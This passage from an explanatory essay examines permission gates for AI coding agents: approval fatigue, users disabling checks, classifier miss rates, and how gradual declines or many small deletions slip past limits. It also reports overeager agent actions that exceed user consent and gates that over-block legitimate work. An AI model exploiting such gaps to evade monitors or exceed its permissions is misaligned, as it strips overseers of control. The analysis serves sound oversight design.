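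A limit that responds to a different signal may react too late. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that gives an agent one of six levels of authority, based on a score for trust, stability and risk. The rule lowers the level only when the score drops by more than 0.1 in one step. It reduced authority at once when conditions suddenly worsened, but when the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, it reduced authority in only 4 of 100 simulated histories. The gate that refuses one large deletion but allows 400 small ones has much the same weakness. Overman and Bayati's method avoids this particular weakness because it adds up every loss, however small.

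### How many requests a person can review

A designer who is unsure where to set the limit can choose a strict one and let a person decide the doubtful cases. This works only if the person still pays attention after many requests. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

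The experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. Anthropic found that testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed.

Users also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information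 for a real decision. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not which files the script will change.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A gate that raised its limit each time a user approved something could therefore allow more than a tired user had meant to agree to.

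One remedy is to ask fewer, broader questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, in addition to asking about risky actions. In the database move, the agent could ask once at the start for permission to pause billing and switch the website, so that the user has more attention left for the deletion.

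### How often automated judges are wrong

Automated judges don't get tired, but their designers also have to choose how strict to make them. Claude Code's classifier has two stages. The first is a quick check that errs towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and the two together:

| Setting | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
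|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the mistaken blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones, while the full classifier would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a company sent everything the first stage flagged to a reviewer who caught only 5% of dangerous commands, the reviewer would probably miss all nine. The company would then be less protected than if it used the full classifier without a reviewer.

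The sample behind the 17% is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A more accurate estimate of impact would not have prevented those mistakes.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against a set of synthetic attacks, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, found that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 scenarios where the user's goal was clear but the permitted target or extent was deliberately left unclear. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The result shows that a single error rate is a poor guide to how auto mode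 handles unclear requests, though the 81% predates Anthropic's August results and does not apply to ordinary work.

Other gates block too many legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for agents on 50 legitimate actions. The system's strictest setting blocked 18, and its default setting blocked none. Most of the mistaken blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise malicious text, which misclassified ordinary actions, such as writing a file, as attacks.

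Clearer rules can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models on a synthetic set of 2,643 tool calls and 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the violation detection rate of all 23 available models by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points and reduced false alarms for 21 of them. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Changing a threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a designer should probably improve the rules before adjusting the limit. Beno works at Agent Approve, and synthetic tool calls may be easier to judge than real ones.

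A judge's mistakes also affect Overman and Bayati's method if the judge supplies the observed losses. The system holds the observed violation rate at the target, so the true rate can rise to the target divided by the share of violations the judge detects. With a target of 10%, a judge that misses 17% of violations would allow a true rate of about 12%, and one that misses 81% would allow about 53%.

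When an agent works independently for longer, these errors have more time to accumulate. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the customer database, a person would review the deletion of the old table even if the classifier would have allowed it. The system would also need to send that person few enough other requests that they read this one.
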